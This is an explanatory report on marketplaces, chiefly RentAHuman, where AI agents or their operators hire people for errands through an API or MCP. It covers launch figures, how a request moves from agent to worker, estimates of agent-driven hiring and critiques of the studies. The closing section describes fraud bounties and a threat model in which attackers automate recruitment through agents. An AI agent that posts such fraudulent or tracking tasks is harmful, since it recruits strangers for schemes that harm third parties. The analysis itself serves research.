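# Marketplaces Where AI Agents Hire Humans for Physical Tasks

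## What are these marketplaces, and where did they come from?

RentAHuman is a website where AI programs can hire people for jobs in the physical world. It opened in February 2026 and is the best known of a handful of such marketplaces. In one job, somebody was paid $70 to stand in a square in downtown Budapest for two hours with a sign that read, in Hungarian and English, "An AI hired me for this job". The customer was actually a person. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), an October article in the Spanish newspaper El País, identified him as Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist and doctoral student who had come across the site during research and wanted to try it. Weiler meant the job as a piece of art, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026).

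On these marketplaces, whoever posts a task is called the requester, whether that is a person, an AI agent or a simple script. Here Weiler was the requester, and the person with the sign was the worker. Weiler posted a bounty, which is a public listing with a price, conditions and one or more places for workers, called spots. A single bounty can offer hundreds of spots. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), an audit of listings on RentAHuman, treats a bounty strictly as an advertisement and not as a completed transaction. This caution is sensible, because the audit centres on 779 task listings from a single day in May 2026, and 404 of them already had the status "cancelled".

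An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling tools and using websites, with limited supervision. Its operator is the person or organisation on whose behalf it runs. Suppose a property firm sets an agent to find empty shops in a city. The agent can read registers and write emails, but it cannot visit the shops. With access to RentAHuman, it could post a bounty for a photograph of a shop front. The agent would then be the requester, the firm its operator, and a passer-by who took the photograph the worker. In the Budapest case, the requester was a man using a browser, not an agent.

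Agents get that access through an API or through MCP. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another without going through a web page. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to give an AI agent outside tools that it can call on its own. RentAHuman publishes a small software package for this. Once an operator installs it, the agent can browse profiles, start conversations, post bounties and hire, according to the Pkg Stats entry *rentahuman-mcp*. The platform holds the requester's money in escrow during the job and passes it on when the requester approves the work.

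A "human in the loop" is usually a person who must review or approve what an automated system does, but these marketplaces reverse that role. The Biggish's *RentAHuman.ai lets AI agents hire humans via API for physical tasks* (2026), a short notice from the site's first days, says that companies normally put people into automated workflows to approve decisions, whereas RentAHuman puts them there to carry decisions out. The worker is still in the loop, since nothing happens without one, but may have no say over what the agent is doing.

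### Forerunners

Programs could buy human work long before there were AI agents. Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in late 2005, according to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026). Its customers, called requesters, posted small jobs that computers did badly, such as picking out the objects in a photograph or transcribing a scanned form, and often paid a few cents for each. A customer's program could submit the jobs, collect the answers and approve or reject them, all through an API. Mechanical Turk's site used the slogan "Human intelligence through an API". *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (The Next Web, 2026) recalls that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called it "artificial artificial intelligence".

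The idea that software can call on a person to do a task is about twenty years old, but two things have changed since. First, the tasks are now physical. Mechanical Turk was a marketplace for "virtual tasks", as an earlier version of Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* put it, and its workers sat at screens. Second, an AI agent can in principle decide by itself what the task is, how to word it and what to do with the answers, in the middle of a larger job and without its operator having thought of hiring anybody. The programs that bought labour on Mechanical Turk were ordinary code, and a person had made those decisions beforehand.

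Amazon stopped taking new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and permanently closed the service on 30 September, according to the current version of Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026). The only reason the company gave was an assessment of its "programs, tools, and services". The Next Web mentions a 2023 study in which up to 46% of the site's workers were using AI to complete their tasks, which suggests that AI was already taking over much of the virtual work. This does not establish that physical work is replacing it, since the two markets overlapped for eight months and RentAHuman is tiny by comparison.

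Errand and freelance platforms supplied the other half of the model. TaskRabbit, for odd jobs, and Fiverr, for freelance services, made it ordinary to hire a stranger online for a single task. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) describes RentAHuman as much the same arrangement with software as the client. By the start of 2026, such clients were easy to find. OpenClaw, an open-source agent formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, let anyone with some technical patience run their own agent. RentAHuman courted OpenClaw users from the beginning. In December 2026, the keywords in the code of its home page, *Hire humans for any task* (RentAHuman), still included both of OpenClaw's former names.

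### Launch and growth

The site's founders, software engineer Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, met at the University of British Columbia. According to Wilkins in *Man Letting AI Rent Human Bodies Says Elon Musk Is His Hero*, Liteplo traces the idea to travels in Japan, where customers can rent a companion by the hour. The site took a day and a half to "vibe-code", or produce by telling an AI in plain language what to write, and went live on 1 February 2026. According to Becher, 130 people had offered their services by the next morning, the total passed 1,000 a day later, and another 145,000 people joined the day after that. Early in this growth, The Biggish reported 324 humans available and five agents connected.

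That early ratio of about 65 people to each agent deserves more attention than the later totals, but the totals made the headlines. Within two weeks the platform was reporting 539,000 registered workers and 4.8 million visits. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), the first empirical study of the site, repeats the platform's figures. The count was close to 600,000 in March. In June the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan ran the headline "700,000 employees work for the businessman 'Artificial Intelligence'" (*700 ألف موظف يعملون لدى رجل الأعمال "الذكاء الاصطناعي"*, 2026). The figure passed 776,000 in July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and on 3 December the home page showed "787k+".

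All of these numbers come from the platform, and no outsider has audited them. If they are accurate, sign-ups surged and then leveled off. More than two-thirds of the December total had signed up by mid-February. The site added about 11,000 profiles between July and December, compared with 145,000 in a single day at the start.

The 700,000 were not employees either. A profile is free to create and commits its owner to nothing, and Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, points out that the number of profiles does not show that there is a matching amount of work. The platform changed its own wording from "humans available" in February to the more modest "profiles" by December. Mechanical Turk had the same gap between registrations and work. It once had more than 500,000 registered workers, but by a 2018 estimate only about 2,000 were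 working at a given moment.

Rough arithmetic shows the scale of the gap on RentAHuman. On 20 February Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 bounties then on public view, which had drawn 50,953 applications in total. Even if each application had come from a different person, which is very unlikely, fewer than one in ten registered workers would have applied for any of them. Tani told Becher in March that workers had finished more than 5,500 jobs, which is roughly one for every hundred profiles.

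The demand figure needs a similar correction. Becher compares some 590,000 workers with 11,300 "active bounties", or about fifty people per task. The 11,300 is probably a count of spots, and one task can offer many. Three weeks earlier, the home page advertised 12,049 "total bounties", and Mehta and Deshkumar found that their 303 listings offered exactly 12,049 spots. They could not confirm how the platform calculated its figure, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the March figure of 11,300 was calculated the same way, the site offered a few hundred separate tasks, and a handful of them, mostly requests for likes and follows on social media, accounted for a large share of the spots.

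### The business

RentAHuman takes a cut of each payout and sells verified status for $9.99 a month. It belongs to the Spring 2026 batch of Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that invests in very young companies and coaches them for a few months. Y Combinator's page on the company, *RentAHuman*, lists a team of three, with Liteplo as the only active founder. On that page, Liteplo claims to have reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks.

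"Recurring" revenue normally means subscriptions, but Becher reports that customers who hire pay no subscription fee. If so, most of the claimed $20,000 probably came from people who had bought the verification badge, and about 2,000 of them would have been enough to produce it. The revenue would then reflect how much people wanted to be hired, and would not be evidence that agents were spending money.

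Both people and agents wrote requests in the site's first weeks, according to heise online's *Rent a human*, and in October Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings still came from "humans who run or use agents". The company has gradually shifted its marketing toward these human customers. Its launch post at Y Combinator still presents AI agents as the customers, but most of the uses it describes are things businesses need, such as recordings of household chores to train robots, photographs taken inside stores, and people for a video shoot. It also mentions a laundromat managed by AI, which is much closer to the original idea of agents hiring people.

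By December the home page featured sign campaigns on busy street corners, comparisons between rival designs, data collection and user testing, and invited visitors to post any task. It still carried the line "AI agents can now hire people in the real world", and the site still offered the API and the MCP server, but the link for visitors who already had an agent was near the bottom of the page.

According to Becher, one of RentAHuman's most successful early promotions paid someone to hold a sign in public that read "An AI paid me to hold this sign". Weiler's Budapest job repeated the idea as art, and a planner for sign campaigns is now listed first among the company's products. The most likely explanation for this shift toward marketing is that several hundred thousand people had signed up, agents did not bring enough work for them, and marketing departments and AI companies had money to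 spend. RentAHuman does let AI agents hire people, but most of what happens on the site is not AI hiring humans.

### Other marketplaces

RentAHuman's closest imitators have hardly any business. On 31 May 2026, YeckehZaare searched three of these marketplaces and found 980 listings on RentAHuman, one on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. A second check in August found no open listings on Human Pages and four on GoHireHumans. Almost all measurements of this kind of market therefore come from one company's website, and they could quickly become outdated if that company's rules or customers change.

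Humwork, a related service, sells online advice from human experts to AI agents but does not offer physical errands. An agent that gets stuck can consult a verified expert, such as an engineer or a lawyer, through Humwork's MCP server, which the company says takes under a minute to add. Both Humwork and RentAHuman are listed in Y Combinator's company directory.

Unlike RentAHuman, which began with agents and then sought human customers, Quest, in Singapore, had a working errand business before it opened to agents. Three graduates of Singapore Management University founded it in 2021 to match people with helpers for deliveries, event staffing and household jobs. It later added an MCP connection so that agents could hire too, and in June 2026 it renamed its consumer service from "Hire a Hero" to "Hire a Human". By July it reportedly had 750,000 users across eight countries and more than 5,000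 new tasks a month.

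## How does a request travel from an AI agent to a worker?

In February 2026 an account called Clawdia used RentAHuman to find someone to take a cold soft drink to a man in Barcelona. The account was connected through MCP, the route meant for AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar reproduce part of the listing, which asked the worker to "meet him today at exactly 19:30 CET" at the door of a named venue. Nobody has reported whether anyone delivered the drink.

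The other steps have to come from the platform's documentation. The most detailed public version is the README (instruction file) for RentAHuman's MCP package, which Pkg Stats reproduces. It dates from May 2026, so some details may have been different when Clawdia posted.

### Three ways in

A requester can reach RentAHuman through the website, with an API key, or through MCP. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify its account. In February the platform's server gave every requester an identifier that began with "user_" for the website, "apikey_" for an API key and "agent_" for MCP. Clawdia's identifier began with "agent_8e844". Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that the server sets this prefix according to how the requester logs in, and that requesters cannot choose it.

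The prefix is reliable evidence of whether a request came through the API or the website, but much weaker evidence of whether a person or an agent sent it. A person who writes a short script gets "apikey_", and an agent that operates a web browser gets "user_". The distinction may also have become less clear since February. Under the May README, an agent that registers itself receives both an identifier starting with "agent_" and an API key, so anyone repeating the February count would first have to check what the prefixes now mean.

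Somebody connects an agent by adding a few lines to its settings. The agent can then open its own account with a name and an email address, which according to the README requires no Google login or human operator. Alternatively, the operator can link the agent to a person by typing a pairing code, such as RENT-A3B7, into the website. Each installation also gets a cryptographic key, which stops outsiders from posting under its identifier, but workers cannot tell from it who runs the agent.

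### From a goal to a list of people

An operator gives the agent a goal, and the agent has to work out that hiring somebody would help. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a paper on the security of MCP servers, describes how the agent's software presents such options to the model. When the software starts, it connects to its MCP servers, collects the name and a plain-language description of every tool they offer, and adds these to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model then picks a tool and calls it, the server carries out the call, and the result goes back to the model.

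RentAHuman's search tool is called "search_humans", and its description begins "Find available humans by skill, rate, name". The model's context includes this tool along with any others the operator has connected, perhaps a calendar or a file reader. Clawdia's operator need not have mentioned hiring. An instruction such as "Get him a cold drink at half past seven" could have been enough, though nobody has published the actual one.

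The agent can search by skill and maximum hourly rate, and the API also accepts a location. The README's example looks for people skilled at "Opening Jars" for no more than $50. The search returns profiles with skills, places, rates, verification badges and addresses for cryptocurrency payments. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman Humans API*, an entry in a catalogue of APIs, lists 16 data fields in each profile.

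No person on either side has to do anything at this stage. The platform emails workers about new messages and application decisions, but the README doesn't mention notifying them when they appear in a search. An agent could compare every registered person in Barcelona and pass over most of them without their knowing.

### Making the offer

The agent can now post a public bounty or approach one worker. If it approaches one worker, it may start a conversation, agree terms and create a "personal bounty" that only that worker can take. A quicker tool, "rent_human", creates the bounty and assigns the worker in a single step. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman Bookings API* lists a similar API call, "Book a human". Bookings made with a valid API key start as "confirmed", with no pending stage. Each response to an agent includes a "next_steps" field with the exact call to make next, so the agent does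 not have to plan the procedure itself.

Clawdia's request was a bounty. To create one, an agent sends a title, a description, the estimated hours, a price and the number of people needed. Almost all of this becomes public. Without logging in, YeckehZaare could read prices, categories, application counts, task descriptions and proof requirements, but not submitted work or payments to workers. In the Barcelona case, anyone with a browser could therefore find out where a particular man would be at 19:30.

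The worker learned the place, the time and what to bring. The requester's display name was Clawdia, and the platform's data labelled the requester "human", as it did for every MCP listing in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample. The worker could not find out whether a person had read the request before it was posted, who was behind the account, or whether the man at the door was expecting anyone. The request was probably harmless, with an agent getting its own operator a drink, but someone who wanted to check that the man was there could have posted the same words.

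Clawdia needed only one worker, but a bounty can have from 1 to 500 spots. The price is per worker, so a requester owes at most the price times the number of spots. In the README's example, ten people hold signs in Times Square for two hours at $75 each, for a total of $750. A social media campaign with 500 spots at $1 per follow can cost up to $500, though the site shows it as one listing at $1.

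This product is an upper limit, and actual hiring in February was far below it. Mehta and Deshkumar count 295 filled spots out of 12,049, or 2.4%, but elsewhere give an overall rate of 0.8%. The two figures conflict, but either one means that requesters had filled very few of the advertised spots. A bounty moves from "open" to "partially filled" and then to "assigned" as the requester accepts people, and the platform automatically rejects the remaining applicants only once every spot is filled. Someone who applies for a 500-spot bounty could therefore wait a long time for an answer.

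### Choosing, checking and paying

Usually no person has to act until a worker reads the bounty and applies. The platform can then alert the agent through a webhook, a web address where a program receives messages. The alert contains the applicant's name and the reference numbers of the bounty and the application. The agent can then fetch the applications and accept one. RentAHuman's home page invites customers to choose someone nearby or "let your AI agent make the match". A simple script could also accept the first applicant every time, without using a language model.

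The accepted worker gets an email. To prevent spam, the platform sends each recipient at most one notification email every four hours, which is awkward for an errand due the same evening. If Clawdia had accepted someone at 17:00 and then sent a message about a different door, the second email might not have gone out before 19:30, and the worker would have had to be watching the site to see the message by then.

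A person on the requester's side is most likely to be needed for payment. For an ordinary account, a direct hire produces a link to a checkout page run by the payments company Stripe, and the money then goes into escrow. The README's instructions for booking a service state that the "operator pays to confirm". Large customers with enterprise accounts skip this and pay after confirming that the work is complete.

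Operators also seem able to arrange the money in advance. API Evangelist lists USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, as a second way to fund escrow. Its *Rentahuman Wallet API* describes a wallet with a spending cap, alerts and automatic top-ups, each of which the requester can set as high as $100,000. If the wallet works as this suggests, an operator could fill it once and let the agent spend up to the cap. The worker might then be the only person who has to act between the goal and the payment.

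Any approval step would then have to come from the operator or the company that makes the agent. Sazabi, whose agent can connect to RentAHuman, lets customers make the connection read-only or turn off individual tools, including those that pay people. API Evangelist, an outside party, suggests rules for agents that cover nine of RentAHuman's API operations and recommend a human in the loop for one. RentAHuman does not have to enforce them.

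After the job, the worker submits proof. For the drink, this might have been a photograph, or the man could have told his agent that it had arrived. The agent can examine the evidence and release the money itself, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a survey that summarises the platform's documentation as of 31 August. The agent that wrote the task can therefore also decide whether the worker has done it properly.

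At least for personal bounties, the worker gets paid even if the requester does nothing. In the README's example, a $200 job for product photographs has a deadline of 1 April, and the money goes to the worker automatically on 3 April unless the requester acts. An unhappy requester can open a dispute by choosing a category, such as "poor_quality", and describing the problem. This freezes the money until one of RentAHuman's administrators has reviewed the case. The review is the only point in the documented process where someone from the platform steps in between the agent and the worker.

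Escrow does not protect every worker. The README uses the words "guaranteed payment" for personal bounties, but its description of ordinary public bounties mentions no deposit. Escrow also cannot help people who do the work as part of their application, before being accepted. Mehta and Deshkumar report that one of them did this, following an Instagram page for a bounty, and was never paid.

### When the answer goes to a program

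When a task asks for information, the result can go straight into a database without a person receiving it. In February an account called GroundAssist, which used API keys, posted at least seven bounties of this kind. One asked workers to phone a public institution and confirm its opening hours. Workers were to submit the number they had dialled, the time of the call and the exact hours through a web address in the listing. Mehta and Deshkumar describe the institution elsewhere in their study as a public library.

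An address like this is a callback URL, where a program receives results. The program can check that the answer has the right format, store it and move on to the next library without anyone looking at it. The person making the calls is then one component of a larger program, much like a temperature sensor. Mehta and Deshkumar call this an "automated sensor network", a closed loop with no human intermediary.

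The evidence for a working loop is weaker than this description suggests. Some of the addresses were Cloudflare tunnels, which give a program on a private computer a temporary public address, and a worker could have reached those. Others began with 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself. A worker who opened one of these links would have connected to their own machine, and their answer would not have reached whoever posted the task. Mehta and Deshkumar treat these addresses as a sign of automation, and software probably did insert them. But the addresses also suggest that nobody had checked the listings and that the system was still a prototype, perhaps one that a developer was testing at home. The study shows that somebody had built a pipeline for answers that no person would need to read, but it doesn't show that any answers came back through it.

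A requester can also build such a system without a callback URL, because the platform's own tools can provide much of the same functionality. Its webhooks report new applications, messages and booking changes, and a program can respond to each of them. This kind of automation is harder for a worker to spot than a strange link in the task description.

### People as callable tools

On Y Combinator's site, RentAHuman's founder describes the company as "turning humans into API's endpoints". An endpoint is an address where a program sends a request and expects a result back. Researchers have tried a gentler version of this idea. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes people to an AI agent roughly as MCP describes software, and lets the agent decide when to call on them.

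In this framework, a person's entry has three parts. Capabilities are what the person can do that the AI does badly, such as judging a story or acting in the physical world. Information is what only that person knows, including preferences and private circumstances. Authority sets out which decisions need the person's approval and what the AI may be told. The agent breaks a task into pieces and decides whether to do each one itself or ask the person.

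Tang and colleagues tested this with 32 people, half of whom planned trips and half of whom wrote story outlines. Each participant did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with the Human Tool system and one with an ordinary chat assistant that had the same domain tools. The order varied between participants, and both systems ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The travel plans had to meet a budget and other fixed constraints that a script could check. A language model scored the stories, and 20 independent raters gave their preferences.

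People did better when the agent was in charge. Average accuracy on the travel plans rose from 72.7% to 86.7%, and the average story score rose from 58.6 to 68.4. Raters preferred the Human Tool stories, which won 61% of their comparisons against 37% for the others. Participants reported less mental effort in the writing task, but the difference in travel planning was not statistically significant. Some said they felt "carried along" by the agent's guidance.

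These results are encouraging for a small study, but it is hard to tell what caused them. Besides calling on people, the Human Tool system had a profile of each participant, divided the work into steps, and followed instructions on how to guide and encourage them. Participants credited the clear steps, which an assistant could provide without treating anybody as a tool. Tang and colleagues also state that they report only significant results, and with so many questionnaires, a few differences could have arisen by chance.

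The bigger problem with applying this to RentAHuman is that the participants were helping with their own task. They knew what the trip or the story was for, and could see what the agent did with their answers. The framework also requires the agent to begin by explaining the goal. A marketplace worker is a stranger, and the agent does not have to explain anything beyond the errand. RentAHuman's profiles cover much of what Tang and colleagues call capabilities, but its documented search and hiring tools have no equivalent of authority, which would tell an agent which decisions it must leave to the person. The experiment is evidence that an agent can coordinate a willing collaborator well, but it did not test the approach with someone who knows only the address and the price.

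Zhu and Cai looked for a general protocol for recruiting, paying and checking human work across different organisations, and found none in the material they examined up to the end of August 2026. Their review was selective, so they could have missed a proposal, but the major protocols clearly don't set terms for hiring a stranger. MCP lets a server ask the agent's own user for missing information, and Agent2Agent, a protocol for exchanging tasks between agents, lets a task pause until more input arrives.

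MCP standardises how an agent calls "accept_application", but RentAHuman sets the terms attached to that call, including when the money goes into escrow, how long a worker waits for it and who settles a dispute. Another marketplace could offer a tool with the same name but different terms.

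## How much of the hiring is done by AI agents?

AI agents probably do very little of the hiring, though nobody has counted the hires directly. Two studies have instead counted listings on RentAHuman. In February 2026, about a third of the listings were submitted through software, and in May about a tenth were labeled as requested by an agent or bot. These figures measure different things, so they don't show a decline.

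### Two snapshots of one website

Mehta and Deshkumar queried the platform's public API on 20 February and retrieved 303 bounties, the oldest from 5 February. They used the prefix on each requester's identifier to determine how the bounty had arrived. Two coders independently read all 303 and marked those that looked like abuse. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they coded what the bounties asked for, not who posted them.

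The sample covers little beyond the site's first weeks. Requesters posted 57% of the bounties between 5 and 9 February. The API left out bounties that had since been hidden or deleted. Mehta and Deshkumar did not remove jokes, so the 303 bounties include two offering about a million dollars each.

YeckehZaare searched the public pages on 31 May and collected 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. He dropped 202 that were promotions, offers of services or posts that didn't ask anyone to do anything, which left 779. Two coders independently recorded what each listing required, and a third person settled disagreements and doubtful cases. The third person made the final decision on 873 of the 981 listings, including 539 for which the coders had already given identical answers. Some searches failed, so the sample is incomplete, and YeckehZaare does not present it as random. He took the requester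 labels from the site's own data.

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Mehta and Deshkumar | YeckehZaare |
| Listings analysed | 303 | 779 |
| Labelled "human" | 300 | 676 |
| Labelled agent or bot | 0 | 72 |
| Other labels | 3 | 31 |
| Posted through an API key or MCP | 99 | not reported |

### What the channel shows

In February, 99 bounties (32.7% of the total) came in programmatically, 52 with an API key and 47 through MCP. The other 204 came through the website.

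Suppose a shop owner tells an AI assistant, "Post a job on RentAHuman, $20 for a photo of my window display." If the assistant posts it through MCP, the bounty counts as programmatic, even though a person chose the task, the price and the site. Now suppose the owner only asks whether the display looks right from the street. If the assistant decides on its own to hire somebody to look, and uses a browser to fill in the form on the website, the bounty counts as human.

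Mehta and Deshkumar call the 32.7% figure a lower bound, which is fair for the share of bounties that software posted. But it may overstate how many bounties an agent decided to post, which could be anywhere from almost none to more than 99.

The percentage also depends on very few requesters. The 99 bounties came from 28 accounts, and the five busiest posted 49 of them. One MCP account posted 20, and without it the programmatic share would have been 28%. The share also fell quickly, to 24.3% after 9 February. That implies about 39% in launch week, when developers were presumably trying out the service. The later figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, but it is based on only about 130 bounties.

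### What the label shows

In February, the site's requester labels were useless for identifying bounties posted by AI agents. The site labeled the requester "human" on 300 of 303 bounties, including, according to Mehta and Deshkumar, every bounty that came through MCP or an API key. Of the other three, two were labeled "other" and one "founder".

By May, 72 listings had an agent or bot label. A change in the site's labelling, or in how requesters used it, is a more likely explanation than the arrival of agents, because there were already 47 MCP bounties in February and none of them had such a label. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that the company can tell the two groups apart because "our users — agents or humans — identify themselves". YeckehZaare told the same reporter that either the user or the platform sets the label, and that no one can verify it from the public data.

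YeckehZaare's own figures give good reason for doubt. The 72 agent-labelled listings appeared under only 20 display names, and one name accounts for half of them. When he removes that name from one of his comparisons, he loses 36 agent-labelled listings and 13 human-labelled ones. Two requesters may have shared the name. If it was one requester, the same account holder was labelled an agent on some days and a human on others, or had an agent post some of the listings and typed the rest.

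Liteplo also told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from people "who run or use agents". This is more credible than the labels, because he can see server records that outsiders cannot, and he attributed the listings to people even though his company markets itself as the place where AI hires people and he has reason to make the agents' share sound large. But the phrase covers both people who own an agent but write the listing themselves and people whose agent does everything, and he gave no numbers for either group.

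### Signs of automation

Mehta and Deshkumar also looked for traces of software in the bounties themselves by measuring the time between consecutive bounties in each channel. The median gap was 240 seconds for the programmatic channels and 2,021 seconds for the website. There were only half as many programmatic bounties as website ones, so their gaps would have been longer if requesters had spread them evenly. The shorter gaps show that the programmatic bounties came in bursts.

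The account with 20 bounties posted them with a median gap of 28 seconds, under the names User, Claude and AnalogLabor. That is too fast for someone composing each listing in a web form, but a person could have posted twenty prewritten texts at that speed or asked Claude to write and post twenty variations. Bursts also occurred outside the programmatic channels. On the website, one gap in six was under a minute, so people also post in batches there or some of the supposedly human requesters were programs driving a browser.

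The second trace is repetition. A text-comparison program found 55 groups of bounties with nearly the same title, including a series of software jobs from one MCP account. Repetition alone is weak evidence, since people often reuse their old advertisements. The callback addresses in GroundAssist's bounties are better evidence, because some pointed back to the worker's own machine, and a person probably wouldn't have typed those.

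Each of the five busiest programmatic accounts showed at least two of these traces, so software probably posted their bounties. The traces don't show whether the software also chose to hire somebody. For example, an MCP account called Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for the design of a robot companion's shell, and specified exact dimensions, screw positions and holes for cameras. The text was in the first person and included the sentence "I need a body." Mehta and Deshkumar consider this consistent with an agent writing on its own, but it is equally consistent with a hobbyist who was building a robot, had given the agent a name and a personality, and told it to find a designer.

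They also concede that they could not rule out a person directing the sessions of Clawdia, the account that ordered the cold drink in Barcelona, or Cursor Agent, an account that posted programming jobs. Finding out would require seeing the instructions each operator gave, which are private.

### What requesters ask for

Only about half of the listings require physical work, even though the idea behind these marketplaces is that agents need people to act for them in the physical world. YeckehZaare's coders put 378 of the 779 May listings, or 48.5%, in this category. A person could do the rest at a screen. Pérez Colomé names marketing campaigns, creative tasks, field research and hiring among the most frequent kinds of assignment.

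The May figure is not comparable with February's, which seems to show much less physical work. In February, 91.7% of bounties allowed workers to do the job remotely, but that figure comes from a setting that the requester chooses, while the May figure comes from people reading the whole listing. A request for a photograph of any local bus stop could be marked "remote" because the worker can live anywhere, even though the job still requires a walk.

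In May, 75.0% of the 72 agent-labelled listings required physical action, compared with 44.7% of the human-labelled ones. Research fieldwork made up 41.7% of the agent-labelled listings and 7.8% of the human-labelled ones. One would expect this pattern if agents mainly hire people to check things in person that may not be online, such as whether a shop is open today.

One or two requesters with a fieldwork project connecting an agent would also produce this result. The 41.7% is 30 listings, and half of the agent-labelled listings came from one name. YeckehZaare found the differences after looking at the data and does not regard any of them as confirmed. Human-labelled requesters posted more fieldwork than agent-labelled ones, about 53 listings to 30, so a worker who takes a fieldwork job on RentAHuman is still more likely to be working for a human-labelled requester.

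### How many people got hired

A listing costs little to post, and most listings had filled none of their spots. Requesters had filled 295 of the 12,049 spots on offer in February. Nine bounties, mostly campaigns for likes and follows on social media, accounted for 194 of the filled spots, and the other 294 bounties accounted for 101.

The status "completed" can't be used to measure how much work people did. In February, 37 bounties had that status, but 35 of them had no filled spots. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters took applicants' work and closed the bounties without accepting anyone. This may have happened in some cases, but requesters who lost interest or found help elsewhere could also have closed bounties without accepting anyone.

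Their paper also disagrees with itself in several places, so readers should handle its totals with care:

- A table gives the overall fill rate as 0.8%, not 2.4%. Leaving out the 194 spots from the nine big campaigns would produce the lower figure, which may be how it came about.
- In one sentence the 295 spots become 295 bounties, so that 97.4% of all bounties appear to be at least partly filled. By the paper's own list of statuses, no more than 85 bounties were assigned, completed or partly filled.
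- The text gives 50,953 applications and the table 29,953. The difference is exactly 21,000, which looks like an editing slip. The lower number matches the breakdown by channel. If it is right, at most 6% of the site's registered workers had applied for anything on the board.
- The paper counts 14 bounties that required someone on site and calls them 8.3% of the sample. Fourteen is 4.6% of 303, and 8.3% would be 25.

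The channel counts are consistent throughout, so the 32.7% still holds. The fill rates by channel come from the same table as the doubtful 0.8%, but they are the only published evidence on how many people programmatic requesters hired. The rates are 1.1% for the website, 0.4% for API keys and 0.3% for MCP. These rounded figures imply roughly twenty filled spots for API keys and MCP together. The real number could be much higher if some of the nine big campaigns came through those channels, which the paper does not specify. But twenty is very few for a fortnight in which the site reported more than half a million registered workers, and it includes any spots where a person told the software what to post.

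There is no equivalent figure for May, because YeckehZaare studied what listings requested and had no data on who did the work or got paid. He does not count the many cancelled listings as failures, since a requester may cancel for many reasons.

The founders' own numbers are higher. In February Liteplo estimated in a Business Insider interview that people had completed roughly 1,000 tasks, according to The Daily Star's *Forget gig apps, this platform lets AI agents hire humans*. He added that he had no precise tool for counting them, which HRD's *AI's latest side hustle* also reports. A month later, Tani gave a figure of more than 5,500. These claims could be true, because direct bookings do not have to pass through the public board and deleted bounties disappear from the API. Still, the only outside count from the same period found 295 filled spots, and neither founder has said how many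 of the completed tasks came from agents.

The comparison was no easier to make in December, when RentAHuman's home page had counters for profiles, countries, and publications that had featured the site, but none for finished jobs.

### Is it a stunt?

Many reporters were skeptical from the beginning. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, written at launch, says the site seems like a joke "and probably is", although it takes the underlying need seriously. Within about a week, Wilkins described a board with many people and few agents in *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work*.

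The jobs the company promoted did not help. A few weeks after launch, Futurism called holding signs in public the site's "go-to gig". RentAHuman's front page featured a man at Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo with a poster that said an AI had hired him to hold it. According to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* (2026), the most heavily promoted sign job was a contest in which only three of the people holding signs would be paid. The same article mentions a more useful errand, collecting a parcel in San Francisco for $40. Thirty people applied, but two days later nobody had done it.

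A sign about being hired by an AI advertises RentAHuman, whoever orders it. It seems fair to call holding one a stunt, even if the holder gets real money, as the one in Budapest did. Such jobs are poor evidence that agents need people for anything.

It is less fair as a description of the whole site. An AI engineer looked through the listings and found "a few legit things" among a lot of spam, according to The Debrief, which drew on a report in Nature. Liteplo also describes a plausible business on Y Combinator's site, collecting data for AI and robotics companies, but those are ordinary corporate customers. RentAHuman could become a large and respectable firm through this kind of work even if no agent ever decided to hire anyone.

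Better evidence that agents do try to hire people comes from the freelance marketplace Upwork. *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026) reports that Hayden Brown, who runs the company, said in March that clients' AI agents had been posting job advertisements there for work they could not finish alone. Upwork was not built for agents and had not set out to attract them, so this activity is hard to dismiss as staged. Brown has a commercial interest in predicting that demand from agents will grow, as she does, but she also said that they were "not very good at it" so far because they did not understand the work well enough. CDO Magazine (2026) adds that the volume was still small and that the agents could not reliably even create an account and post a job.

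Brown gave no figures, and she was talking about the agents of early 2026. But her account shows how an agent can be a customer on a website made for people, where a count of API and MCP posts would miss it.

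## What harm can be bought through them?

Most of the abuse that researchers have found on RentAHuman is ordinary online fraud. Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 bounties in February 2026 and found among them offers of money for fake accounts, stand-ins at job interviews and social media followers. They also claim that a marketplace selling physical errands to software gives attackers a new way to act in the physical world without recruiting accomplices in person. Their evidence for the fraud is solid, but very little of what they found supports this broader claim.

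### Who might misuse the site

Mehta and Deshkumar describe three kinds of attacker in their threat model (a description of who might attack a system and how) and say how much evidence they have for each.

A malicious person might use the API or MCP to automate recruitment, with software posting the tasks and sorting the replies. Mehta and Deshkumar count this kind of attacker as observed because somebody had posted account-fraud bounties with API keys. They also cite the impersonation bounties, but those were posted through the website, so they are evidence of malicious intent but not of automation. The account-fraud bounty they describe in most detail was also posted through the website.

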